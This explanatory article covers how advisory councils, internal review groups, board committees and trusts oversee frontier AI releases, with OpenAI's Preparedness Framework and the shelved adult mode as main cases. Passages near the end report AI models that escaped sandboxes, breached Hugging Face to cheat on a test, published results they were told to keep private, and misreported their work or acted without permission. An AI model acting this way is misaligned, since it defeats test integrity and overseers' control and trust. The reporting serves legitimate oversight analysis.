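# Advisory boards and research leads in frontier AI companies and government agencies

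## What these bodies and roles do, and the powers they hold

Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. A range of bodies now help judge whether a new model is safe enough to release. Companies consult councils of outside experts, run standing groups of employees who examine models, and give board committees a say over safety. At Anthropic, a group of trustees elects most of the directors. Research leads, the senior scientists who direct technical safety work, report test results to the people in charge. Governments have their own testing institutes and expert committees.

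These bodies differ most in what they can do when a company's management disagrees with them. An outside council can write a letter, while a board committee in at least one company can block a model's release.

### From training to release

A model starts as a very large set of numbers, which computers adjust over weeks or months until the model predicts its training data well. Developers then train it further to follow instructions, use software tools and refuse dangerous requests, testing it along the way. The release decision determines who gets the model, when, and with what safeguards. It also covers use inside the company, where staff may use a model long before any customer sees it.

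Companies publish safety frameworks that set the safeguards a model needs before further development or release, based on the dangerous capabilities found in testing. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, covers biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and the ability of AI to speed up AI research, with two thresholds for each. A model reaches the High threshold if it would significantly increase the risk of severe harm by an existing route. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must have adequate safeguards before it deploys such a model. A model reaches the Critical threshold if it would open a new kind of route to severe harm, and OpenAI then needs safeguards during development as well.

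OpenAI runs automated tests on each covered model, having fixed in advance the scores that signal a possible threshold crossing. To estimate what a determined attacker could get out of the model, testers use a version that almost never refuses, give it the best available tools, and still treat the result as a lower bound. They write up the results in a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders from several parts of the company. The group can ask for slower and more expensive evidence, such as laboratory studies or attacks by human experts. If a model has crossed a threshold, staff also prepare a Safeguards Report on how the harm could come about, how well each protection works and what risk remains. The group then recommends release, asks for more evaluation, or finds the safeguards insufficient and proposes changes. The chief executive, or someone the chief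 executive names, makes the decision. A board committee can review it, and the board can reverse it.

The law now covers part of this. In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to comply with California's frontier AI law and the European Union's code of practice. Its bar for severe harm is far lower and includes a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Not For Private Gain (2026), an advocacy group that monitors OpenAI's restructuring, notes that OpenAI risks penalties in California if it breaks this newer framework. The group therefore worries about the promises that appear only in the older one.

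No framework settles every case in advance. According to the same group, in August 2026 OpenAI was treating its Astra model as a Critical cyber risk, at first provisionally, but had not yet written the safeguards that level requires, so someone had to decide what to do without them.

### Directors, stockholders and public benefit

In an ordinary corporation, the stockholders elect the directors and can remove them. The board chooses and oversees the chief executive, who hires and manages everyone else. The board can also hand part of its legal authority to a committee of its members. *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Anthropic's account of its own governance, argues that all the main mechanisms in this chain push directors towards the stockholders' financial interests.

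A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and a stated public purpose, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* describes in Anthropic's case. Anthropic's purpose is to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity", as quoted in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). This legal form gives directors room to put safety ahead of profit, but it does not make them accountable to the public, because only stockholders can elect, remove or sue them. Anthropic gave this as its reason for adding a trust.

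OpenAI's company is also a public benefit corporation, controlled by a nonprofit. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed when it restructured that October, the nonprofit's board appoints and can remove the company's directors. On safety and security issues, those directors may consider only the mission, without balancing it against stockholders' financial interests.

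### Why companies need such bodies at all

Nothing in this chain ensures that the person with authority understands the evidence. The engineers who run a cyber evaluation know what the model did and how much to trust the score, but they cannot cancel a launch. The chief executive can cancel it but may be unable to tell an alarming score from an ordinary one. Directors are even further removed from the evaluations, and those on OpenAI's safety committee serve part-time.

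Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) argue in *Who Can Say No?* that different parties hold the ability to build, the ability to check and the authority to stop, and that no structure connects the three. The second claim seems too strong, because OpenAI's process for getting from tests to decisions is such a structure, whatever its faults. Their condition for real control is more useful. It requires identifiable people to have information, authority, independence and time while stepping in can still change the outcome.

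People can miss the significance of information even when nobody hides it. In May 2026 OpenAI engineers noticed unauthorised network traffic from AI agents in the company's tests. They did not grasp its wider significance until an audit in July, the same month the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

### Four powers

To *advise* is to give an opinion that the decision-maker may ignore. Unless somebody has promised otherwise, an adviser has no right to hear about a decision beforehand, and the company can go ahead without waiting for advice. Most research leads, however senior, are in this position unless the chief executive has delegated the decision to them.

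A group *reviews formally* when nobody may take the decision until the group has reported. The report's contents are not binding, so a chief executive can read a damning review and still release the model. This meaning is narrower than the everyday one and excludes some groups that look like reviewers. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group must assess every covered release, but OpenAI reserves its leadership's right to decide without the group's participation and states that the group cannot "filibuster". On paper, the group therefore advises rather than formally reviews, though it follows a very regular procedure.

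To *delay* is to stop a release until the company meets certain conditions. A body has this power if it can keep a model unreleased when the chief executive disagrees. If it must persuade someone instead, it has only a right to be heard. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the nonprofit's board, has the power to delay on paper. Under the agreement with the California Attorney General, it can require protective measures, including a halt, even where the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release.

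The power to *appoint or remove* is the power to choose and dismiss the people who make decisions, or the people who supervise them. It does not include control over individual decisions. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects and can remove a majority of the company's directors. The trust cannot dismiss the chief executive directly and must work through the directors it elects, according to NDTV Profit's reporting on the company's 2026 share prospectus. One body can hold more than one power, and Anthropic says the trust also advises the board and the leadership.

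None of the four is the power to decide, which normally rests with the chief executive, though they are easily confused with it when a company acts cautiously. Beaumont (2026) reported in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* that in late September 2026 OpenAI held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra over security concerns its researchers had voiced. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and on how it told users about its work, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. OpenAI presented this as its own decision. The researchers evidently had considerable influence, but they were only giving advice, and management can also release a model against such advice.

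An outside tester examines the model and can warn or publish, but often only because the company has let the tester in. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI says only that it "may solicit and obtain input" from external experts. A regulator's authority comes from law, so the company cannot withdraw it. Rosenbacke and colleagues use banking to show how supervisors differ from evaluators. A bank supervisor does not depend on the bank for pay, and can move from a question to a warning to an order that freezes a product. As of October 2026, they could find no frontier company that had described who outside the company could stop anything. Several of the companies have still asked for more outside checking. OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026), for example, calls for a stronger CAISI, the US government's testing centre for frontier AI.

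### An invented example: one test result, four bodies

In this invented example, a company called Larkfield plans to release a model on a Thursday, nine days away. In a cyber test, the model found and exploited previously unknown flaws in 6 of 20 well-defended systems with no human help. That rates at least High on a scale like OpenAI's, because the model automates finding and exploiting flaws that matter in practice. The safety team cannot rule out Critical, which would mean working attacks on many hardened real-world systems. The monitor meant to catch malicious users missed 15 of 100 trial attacks. The chief executive has read a summary, believes a competitor's model is nearly as capable, and wants to keep the date.

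Larkfield's outside council can advise the company but cannot block a release. It hears of the result on Friday and writes that the company should wait. The chief executive thanks the members but releases the model on Thursday. The members can resign, or go public if their contracts allow it, and that may embarrass Larkfield.

If the result goes instead to a group with the power of formal review, the Thursday release will probably be delayed, because the group has not reported. The group asks for a second round of tests, takes three weeks, and concludes that the monitor is too weak. The chief executive releases the model the next morning. The review has delayed the release by three weeks, during which the engineers may have fixed part of the problem, and has created a written record that the chief executive knew about it. A group that withheld its report for a year would in effect be taking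 a power to delay that nobody gave it, which is presumably why OpenAI ruled out the filibuster.

A board committee with the power to delay a release can refuse to approve it until the monitor catches 98 of 100 attacks in a fresh trial, run by people who did not build the monitor. The chief executive can argue, propose a limited release to vetted security firms, or appeal to the full board if Larkfield's rules permit that, but cannot release the model on Thursday. The committee's decision depends on the information it receives. If the summary had left out the 15 missed attacks, the members would have had little reason to act. And if Larkfield's staff already use the model, a halt that covers only public release does not reduce the risk from that internal use.

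Trustees who elect the directors cannot stop the launch. They can telephone the directors, who may well listen to people who control their seats. If that fails, the trustees can replace directors, and the new board can overrule or dismiss the chief executive, but nine days is probably too short for all of this. If Larkfield lets anyone download the model, no later board can recall it. If the trustees' power has any effect, it comes earlier, because a chief executive who expects their directors to ask about the monitor has a reason to fix it before setting a date. Anthropic makes a similar argument for its own trust, which it expects to shape the leadership's incentives over the long run and to stay out of day-to-day decisions.

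An outside tester who got the same result could warn Larkfield, but would have no more effect than the council did. A regulator might penalise the company afterwards if the release broke its published framework.

How much each power matters depends on the time span. A committee that can delay matters far more over nine days than trustees who can appoint, but the trustees may matter more over five years, because a board can usually change what its committees are allowed to do.

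### Five questions to ask of any body

A body's powers are only part of its design. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023), in *How to design an AI ethics board*, identified five choices a company faces when setting up such a board: its responsibilities, its legal structure, its membership, how it makes decisions and whether those decisions are binding, and its resources. The same questions apply to committees, review groups and trustees.

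A body's responsibilities depend on how far its powers extend as well as what kind they are. OpenAI's committee has an approval right over actions "relating to safety and security", and Not For Private Gain criticizes OpenAI for never saying publicly how broadly it interprets those words. Legal structure determines who can take a power away. The Safety Advisory Group exists under a policy that the company can rewrite. The committee's approval right rests on a contract between the nonprofit and the company, and California's attorney general must get advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority. The trust's power rests on a special class of Anthropic shares, although under the original 2023 design a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent.

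OpenAI's leadership picks the members of its Safety Advisory Group for one-year terms, while Anthropic's trustees elect their own successors. Decision-making can rest with one person, since the chair of the Safety Advisory Group makes any final decision the group needs. Resources are the least visible of the five. OpenAI's company must give the nonprofit the staff and services it reasonably needs, but in September 2026 Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that anyone worked, even part-time, on helping the nonprofit oversee the company.

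The table sets out the main bodies and roles by the power each has on paper.

| Body or role | Power | Who serves | Who appoints them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside advisory council | Advise | Experts from outside the company | The company |
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Advise, on every covered release | OpenAI leaders from several departments | The chief executive or a designee |
| Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council | Advise, on whether a model should proceed | Employees | The company |
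| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Delay | Part-time directors of the nonprofit | The nonprofit's board |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Appoint and remove most directors; advise | Trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic | Sitting trustees (Anthropic's board chose the first five) |
| Research lead in a company | Advise, or decide where the chief executive delegates | A senior scientist | The company's management |
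| Government testing institute | Test and report from outside | Government scientists and officials | The government |
| Expert committee for a government | Advise | Mostly outside experts | The government or international body it serves |

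## Outside advisory councils: what happens when a company rejects the advice

An outside advisory council's lack of formal power matters mainly when executives want something the advisers think is wrong, as happened at Axon in 2022 and at OpenAI in 2026. Google's 2019 council failed before it had given any advice.

### Google's council of 2019

Google announced its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council in late March 2019. The council was to meet four times that year to discuss hard questions under the company's AI principles, such as facial recognition and fairness in machine learning. Most of its eight members were academics, but the dispute was about two who were not, Heritage Foundation president Kay Coles James and drone company chief executive Dyan Gibbens. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a petition against James, whose foundation is a right-wing think tank, over her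 positions on transgender rights and immigration, and one of the academics withdrew. Google closed the council about a week after announcing it.

Google therefore never had any advice to reject. It had created the council by announcement and could end it the same way. Google's employees had no formal role, but that week they influenced the company more than the council ever did.

### Axon's ethics board

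Axon sells Tasers, body cameras and software to police forces. It is not a frontier AI company, but its AI and Policing Technologies Ethics Board lasted long enough for Axon to follow some of the board's advice and ignore some. The board, whose members included legal scholars, computer scientists, civil liberties advocates and people with police experience, advised Axon on the ethics of products it was considering. In 2019 the board recommended against putting facial recognition on body cameras, and Axon agreed to hold off.

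In 2022 Axon consulted the board about drones that carry Tasers. A majority opposed even a limited trial by police. That May a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. Soon afterwards Axon announced, without first consulting the board, that it would develop Taser drones for schools, a far wider use than the police trial. Nine of the 11 members resigned, which effectively ended the board.

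Axon paused the project within days of announcing it. Many other people were criticising the plan, so it is hard to say how much the resignations contributed. They probably helped, because the members could tell the public that they had already advised against a much smaller version. But Axon also lost the people who had persuaded it not to use facial recognition, and they would not review its next questionable product.

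### OpenAI's council and the plan for erotic chat

OpenAI introduced its council on 14 October 2025. *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) describes the members' role as advising the company, posing questions and helping define healthy interactions with AI for people of all ages. OpenAI planned regular check-ins and recurring meetings on subjects such as how ChatGPT should behave in sensitive situations. It wrote, "We remain responsible for the decisions we make", so the council's advice was not binding.

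The members were mostly researchers on technology and mental health, including David Bickham of Boston Children's Hospital, who studies how social media affects young people, and David Mohr of Northwestern University, who studies how technology can help treat depression and anxiety. OpenAI had already consulted many of the experts informally, and their feedback had shaped the tone of the messages that tell parents a teenager may be in distress. Ars Technica's article *OpenAI unveils “wellness” council; suicide prevention expert not included* pointed out that the council had no expert on suicide prevention. This was awkward because the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself that April, were suing OpenAI over ChatGPT's part in his death.

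Hours after OpenAI introduced the council, its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced on X that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults. Altman had not warned the company's staff, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. The council had first met only the week before, and its members probably knew no more than the staff did.

The plan, which became known as "adult mode", reversed a ban on erotica that OpenAI had adopted in late 2021. The fullest account of the dispute is a Wall Street Journal article, also published by Hindustan Times as *OpenAI's Bid to Allow X-rated Talk Is Freaking Out Its Own Advisers*, which draws on internal documents and anonymous sources. OpenAI had imposed the ban after its models, running inside the text adventure game AI Dungeon, steered some players into scenes of sexual violence they had not asked for. By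 2025 Altman argued that the company should "treat adult users like adults", and he had also suggested that explicit content would bring in users and revenue. Some employees objected to the ban because people had once used similar reasoning to suppress discussion of LGBT topics.

OpenAI planned to allow erotic text, but not images, voice or video. Council members expressed strong reservations, but OpenAI then told them it was going ahead anyway. When they met company representatives in January 2026, they were furious and unanimously opposed the plan. They warned that users could become emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and that minors would find ways into the sexual chats. One member, referring to users who had killed themselves after forming intense bonds with the chatbot, said OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". OpenAI did not change its plan at that point.

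### The age-detection error

The warning about minors concerned a system that OpenAI was already building to estimate whether a user is under 18, without asking everyone for an identity document. According to The Indian Express' *Why ChatGPT is launching a teen version with stronger safeguards* (2026), the software uses signals such as the subjects users discuss, when they use ChatGPT and how old their account is. Adults it mistakes for minors lose some features until they verify their age, while a child it mistakes for an adult could get into erotic chats.

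Hindustan Times reported that the software at one point misclassified minors as adults about 12% of the time. ChatGPT had about 100 million users under 18 each week, so an error of that size would have classed some 12 million of them as adults. Not all of them would have sought erotica, but even a 1% error rate would have classed a million minors as adults. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), which relays reporting by the Financial Times, gives a figure of about 10%. That figure seems to count all misclassified users, so it may measure something different.

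If OpenAI demands stronger evidence before treating anyone as an adult, it will let fewer minors through but misclassify more adults. Some adults were already complaining in March that ChatGPT took them for teenagers, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI delays 'Adult Mode' for ChatGPT*. An OpenAI spokeswoman told the Journal that the system performed about as well as others in the industry and would never be completely foolproof. This does not really answer the council, because its members had said that minors would get in and the spokeswoman agreed that some would.

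### From postponement to an indefinite hold

Altman had promised the feature for December 2025, but the launch date first slipped before the January meeting. In December he declared a "code red" and told teams to concentrate on the core of ChatGPT until the first quarter of 2026, according to Shrivastava's *OpenAI reportedly delays release of 'Adult mode' in ChatGPT again*.

In early March 2026 OpenAI postponed the launch again, this time without a new date. A spokesperson said the company wanted to focus on work that was "a higher priority for more users right now", such as making the model more intelligent and more personal. The spokesperson added that the company still believed in treating adults like adults, but that "getting the experience right will take more time". The Journal's sources said internal concerns and technical problems had also contributed to the delay.

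Later that month OpenAI put the feature on hold indefinitely. It wanted to do long-term research on the effects of sexually explicit conversations and emotional attachment before deciding, according to The Star's *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026). The Next Web, citing the Financial Times, gives further reasons. Engineers had trained the models to avoid sexual content and found it hard to reverse this safely. When they used training data that included sexual material, the models also produced scenes of incest and bestiality, which proved difficult to filter out. Some employees could not see how the product served OpenAI's mission, and some investors asked why the company would risk its reputation for a "relatively small upside".

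The timing also fitted a wider change of strategy. Thubron reports in *ChatGPT isn't getting spicier* that OpenAI closed its video app, Sora, in the same week, and was moving towards business customers and away from what it called "side quests". The serious risks of sexual content were also clear by then, because people had used Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to make fake sexual images of real people, including children.

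Adult mode has stayed on hold. In August 2026 OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for teenagers that avoids romantic and sexual conversation and uses age prediction to decide who gets it. According to 24tv.ua's *ChatGPT для подростков уже запущен, но у экспертов есть серьезные сомнения*, child-safety experts complained that the company had published no error rates for the system. Outsiders therefore could not tell whether the 12% had fallen. Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that in September adult mode still had no launch date and ChatGPT still restricted erotica. No launch had been reported by early December.

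### What the council changed

OpenAI ended up doing roughly what its council wanted, but the council may not have been the reason. The December delay came before the January meeting. By March, the company's age-detection system was letting too many minors through, its models were producing illegal scenarios, and it had other products it considered more important. Any of these problems or priorities might have delayed the launch even without the council's advice.

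OpenAI also knew about the psychological risks without the council's help, because its employees had listed compulsive use, emotional overreliance, a drift towards more extreme content and the crowding out of offline relationships. In 2024, before the council existed, some employees and executives had proposed a range of pornographic products. Colleagues objected that OpenAI was already struggling to protect users' mental health, and the proposals did not go ahead.

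Two things suggest that the council's objection may have contributed to the hold. First, OpenAI said it would use the hold to study emotional attachment, which was one of the council's main worries. If the company had stopped only because of faulty filters and age checks, it could have promised to fix those and then launch. Second, publicity may have mattered. The Journal reported the council's objection in March, after the second postponement, and OpenAI announced the indefinite hold later that month. By then, the unanimous opposition of OpenAI's chosen experts and the phrase "sexy suicide coach" were public, and both could damage the company's reputation.

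The council probably did not cause the postponement in early March, but it may have helped turn it into an indefinite hold, mostly because its objection became public. Testimony from the investors or executives involved could settle this, but the published accounts do not show how much weight any of them gave to the council. OpenAI has kept the option of launching the feature later and does not need the council's consent.

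### What ignored advisers can still do

Advisers whose advice a company rejects can keep arguing in private, make their objection public, or resign.

Council members risk the least by objecting privately, because they keep their access and can try again on the next product. Private objections work best when executives have missed something or are undecided, but by January OpenAI's executives had heard the council's reservations and made up their minds. Executives can also ignore an objection with little consequence as long as nobody outside knows about it.

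Going public makes rejecting the advice more damaging to the company, but the advisers may have signed confidentiality agreements, and a company that expects to read its advisers' views in the newspaper will probably tell them less. A leak avoids some of these problems. At OpenAI, people familiar with the matter anonymously described the January meeting to the Journal. They may have been council members or OpenAI employees. Leaks are an unreliable safeguard because they depend on someone taking a personal risk and on a journalist finding the story interesting, and a dispute about erotica is much easier to get into a newspaper than one about the statistics of a cyber evaluation.

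Resignation is the most visible protest, and advisers can use it only once. It works better in a group. One departure may look like a personal quarrel, but when nine out of 11 advisers resign, the company has little to say in its defence. Threatening to resign may achieve more than resigning, because advisers can bargain over changes only while they hold their seats. Resigning also lets the company replace them with more agreeable people.

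Advisers who leave quietly lose most of this effect. Andrew Przybylski, a professor of human behaviour and technology, was on OpenAI's council when it started. By June 2026, OpenAI's page about the council no longer listed him and did not explain why, so readers could not tell whether he had resigned in protest, finished an agreed term or left for some unrelated reason.

### Do councils mainly lend respectability?

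Critics accuse companies of using ethics bodies for "ethics washing", or looking responsible without changing their behavior. Some of the claims behind this charge have better support than others.

A company with an outside advisory council picks the advisers, decides what to ask them and can ignore their advice. This is plainly true of Google, Axon and OpenAI, but people without formal power often influence decisions, as Google's employees did.

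Critics add that a company gains from having a council whether or not it listens, and there is good evidence for this too. When OpenAI launched a feature that can alert a user's chosen contact if the user seems to be in serious danger, it said the council had informed the work. Its announcement, *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT*, quotes praise for the feature from Munmun De Choudhury, a council member. Her praise may be entirely deserved, but OpenAI chooses which of its advisers' opinions to publish, and it did not publish what they thought of adult mode.

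The next claim is that companies follow advice only when they give up little by doing so. The advice that OpenAI has described taking fits this quite well. Experts told it which parental controls to build first and how to word its alerts, but OpenAI had already decided to build both. It overruled them on whether to launch adult mode at all. Axon's decision on facial recognition is the best counterexample, since the board talked the company out of a possible product. Even there, Axon may have given up little, because the technology was then too unreliable for the job. The public record is also skewed toward open disputes, because nobody reports it when an adviser privately talks an executive out of a bad idea.

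To conclude from this that councils mainly lend respectability, critics have to show that councils do little else and that the respectability has consequences. The usual worry is that a council reassures people who would otherwise demand binding rules. OpenAI's council does not seem to have had this effect. By March 2026 the company faced at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to deaths, and the US Federal Trade Commission was investigating how chatbots affect children.

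Council members do bring expertise that a company full of engineers lacks, as defenders of councils point out, but the company could also hire experts. OpenAI has hired mental health specialists and consults a network of more than 260 doctors. A stronger argument for outside advisers is that their careers do not depend on the company. Ryan Beiermeister, OpenAI's vice president for product policy, opposed adult mode, and OpenAI later fired her. OpenAI says it fired her for sex discrimination, which she denies, and not for her opposition. Whatever the reason for her firing, an employee who objects to a chief executive's favourite project risks more than a professor with a job elsewhere.

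Defenders also argue that a council makes a warning riskier to ignore, and this seems to be their better argument. If OpenAI had launched adult mode in the spring and a teenager had come to harm, the company could not have said that nobody had foreseen it. Lawyers for the family would have looked for records of the January meeting, and journalists would have quoted the council's members.

This effect depends on the respectability that critics complain about. OpenAI had publicly presented the members as leading experts, so their unanimous opposition was more newsworthy than a letter from other psychologists would have been. But it became news only because someone disclosed it. When OpenAI introduced the council, it promised to keep "sharing what comes out of this work", but it did not promise to publish advice it rejected or explain why.

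## Internal review groups at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Employees on an internal review group see test results long before an outside council would, and staff have to bring models to them at set points. But executives choose these employees, and at OpenAI executives can also overrule them.

### From a fixed score to a judgement

OpenAI announced its Safety Advisory Group in December 2023. MediaNama's *OpenAI to establish a Safety Advisory Group for reviewing frontier AI models* (2023) describes the original plan, in which a new Preparedness team would score each model on four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. OpenAI could release a model only if it scored "medium" or below with its safeguards in place, and could develop it further only if it scored "high" or below. The team would send its reports to the group and to the company's leaders.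 The leaders would make the decisions, which the board could veto.

That rule left the group little to interpret once it had the score, but the score was a weak measure of risk. OpenAI got it by rerunning its capability tests on the model with the safeguards switched on, a method it later called a "flawed approach". A model may refuse every question in such a test and still help an attacker who has found a way around its refusals.

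In April 2025 OpenAI replaced the score with a judgement. The group now assesses whether a High model's safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. This probably made the assessments better, but outsiders can no longer use a score to tell whether the company has broken its rule.

### How the group works

The framework describes the group's members only as OpenAI leaders, while OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) calls them "internal safety leaders". The framework reserves no seats for safety staff, so it would allow the chief executive to appoint the head of a product team. It also has no voting rule, since the chair has the final word. OpenAI expects to rotate the role of chair.

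Before anyone tests a model, the group approves the threat models, which are accounts of how an AI system could lead to severe harm. These determine what testers look for. The group also decides whether the framework covers unclear cases. A model that has not changed may still need a new review if OpenAI wants to publish its weights or let customers train it further. Within the process, the group makes the final decision on threat models and on which cases the framework covers, but it only makes recommendations about releases.

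When the test results arrive, the group considers both the model's scores and how sound the tests were. If the model has crossed a threshold, the group then examines the safeguards against malicious users and against a misaligned model, meaning one that causes harm on its own initiative. For malicious users, OpenAI might argue that the model refuses dangerous requests even under attack, that monitors would catch the user in time, or that only trusted people have access. Each argument needs its own evidence, such as how much effort expert attackers needed to get past the refusals, or how quickly staff fixed earlier vulnerabilities. For a misaligned model, OpenAI might argue that it cannot act alone long enough to cause harm, that it reliably follows instructions, or that it cannot reach the systems it would need.

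The group also considers what other companies' models already make possible. If a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first confirm the facts, judge that the change would not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and publicly acknowledge the change. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. An internal group is badly placed to apply this exception strictly, because its colleagues will want to use it when a competitor is ahead.

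OpenAI asks the group to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. In practice, this means the group must find the least disruptive fix that is adequate. OpenAI could instead have made the product team responsible for showing that a launch is safe.

OpenAI commits to recording what the group recommends to the chief executive and why, and to publishing its own reasons for releasing a major model. It does not commit to publishing the group's recommendation, so outsiders cannot work out how often leaders have rejected the group's advice. Employees may ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation, except where the information is highly sensitive, so an executive who overrules the group has to expect that colleagues will find out. Employees can also report breaches of the framework, but overruling the group is not a breach.

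### What the 2026 framework changed

The Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 kept the group in the same place in the chain. When it published the document, OpenAI (2026) called the older Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach, and the new framework refers readers to the older one for how the company decides on releases. The group's duties changed in three smaller ways.

The group's recommendations now inform a legally significant document. In it, OpenAI justifies accepting the remaining risks of each covered model and lists the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. A chief executive who wanted to release a model against the group's advice would need a written argument that still convinces a reader, perhaps a regulator, who compares it with that advice.

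The range of risks is also wider. OpenAI dropped persuasion from the Preparedness Framework in 2025, but the 2026 document restores a version of it as "harmful manipulation", alongside loss of control. The group will have little information to work with on manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and thinks monitoring after release suits the problem better than testing beforehand.

The group has a smaller role in changing the rules themselves. It reviews every proposed change to the Preparedness Framework and makes a recommendation. For the newer framework, the group, the general counsel and other executives may propose changes, and OpenAI's lawyers run the process. Material changes go to the Safety and Security Committee and to the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary, which is responsible for the company's models in the European Union. Because the group's role in the newer framework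 is only to propose changes, it may not get to comment on changes others propose, though it makes sense for lawyers to manage a document written to satisfy the law.

OpenAI had no Critical safeguards ready for Astra because its older framework had not kept up with the models. In 2025 the company had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, and had promised to halt further development of such a model until it had specified the safeguards. On 7 August 2026 it paused internal work on Astra, as it had promised. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reports that eleven days later the work was still on hold while engineers moved it to more secure systems, and that OpenAI was planning to revise the framework. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the company had confirmed the rating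 for GPT-6 Astra by 3 September.

### Reviews before anyone outside has the model

Most of this procedure leads up to a release, but OpenAI's worst incidents of 2026 happened earlier. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* describes two that the company disclosed in July. In one, models without their usual guardrails breached Hugging Face to cheat on a cybersecurity test whose answers were in its database. In the other, an unreleased model that had been told to keep its benchmark results private hacked its way onto the internet and posted them publicly. The Preparedness Framework already covered systems that only employees use if they were a big enough step forward, but a group that mainly judges launches would have reviewed the models in both incidents too late.

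OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into three stages. In the research stage, staff train and test the model in sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments). In internal deployment, employees use it for practical work. In external deployment, customers get access to it. A model must pass a formal safety review to move from one stage to the next.

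It is less clear whether the Safety Advisory Group does the reviewing. OpenAI writes that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the group and overseen by the board's committee. Under the 2025 framework, the group reviews every covered deployment, so "may" looks like a weaker requirement. A more charitable reading is that the new stages create many more decisions than one panel of busy leaders could handle, and that the group must still review releases. OpenAI could clarify this by stating which decisions must go to the group.

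The company has also begun to write safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each step. For example, a safety case for the claim that a model in training cannot reach the internet would list the barriers, such as the sandbox, the virtual machine around it and the network that cuts off the whole cluster. It would then give evidence that each barrier holds, such as that OpenAI's strongest models had tried to get out and failed. Unlike an ordinary test report, a safety case has to include reasons why the results are enough, and a reviewer can challenge any step of the argument.

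OpenAI acknowledges that it does not yet produce safety cases to the standard of aviation or nuclear power. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published in late September 2026, calls them an "aspirational north star". The company's nearer goal is to require structured safety documents before staff continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks.

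An incident eight days before that post shows how such an argument can fail. A model in training that was supposed to have no internet access reached a public chatbot by exploiting a flaw in the system that looks up internet addresses. A safety case written the week before might well have listed the network barrier as sound. The monitoring software was separate from that barrier, and Mint reports that it raised an alert after 15 minutes and that the run stopped about two and a half hours later. OpenAI then suspended training, evaluations and tool use for its most powerful models.

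### Who held back GPT-6.1 Astra?

OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but announced on 28 September that it was holding the model back. Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης* relays the Wall Street Journal's interview with Saachi Jain about the decision. The model was better than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, at writing and at finishing demanding tasks without help, but less honest with users about what it had and had not done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission and sometimes tried to use outside tools and services when that might be unsafe.

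Jain described the problem as a trade-off. OpenAI wants a model that keeps working when it runs into difficulty, and GPT-6.1 Astra was less prone than earlier models to what the company calls laziness. But a model trained to push past obstacles may also try to get past a missing permission.

The decision had drawbacks for OpenAI, which announced it the day before its annual developer conference, where it has often presented new models. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) adds that the model was meant for both ChatGPT and Codex, the company's coding agent. But releasing a model known to be more deceptive than the last one would have been embarrassing, since OpenAI had spent the summer explaining rogue agents and Sam Altman had called that same month for a slower pace of development.

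Nobody has said publicly which body made the decision. Reporter.gr, CBS News and OpenAI's November post all attribute it to the company. Jain announced the decision but may not have made it. The accounts do not mention a recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group, a ruling by Altman or a vote of the board's committee.

Under the framework, OpenAI tracks three kinds of capability. Dishonesty and exceeding one's authority are not among them, so these failings alone would not have crossed a threshold, but they would have mattered for the safeguards. If a model is highly capable in a tracked area and can also carry out long attacks unaided, the Safeguards Report has to address misalignment. Two of the arguments OpenAI can make there are that the model follows instructions and that it shows very little deception, and GPT-6.1 Astra's results would have weakened both. The group therefore probably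 saw the evidence and may well have advised against release. It is also possible that Jain's team found that the model did not meet the team's own alignment standards, and that management agreed before the group had anything to decide.

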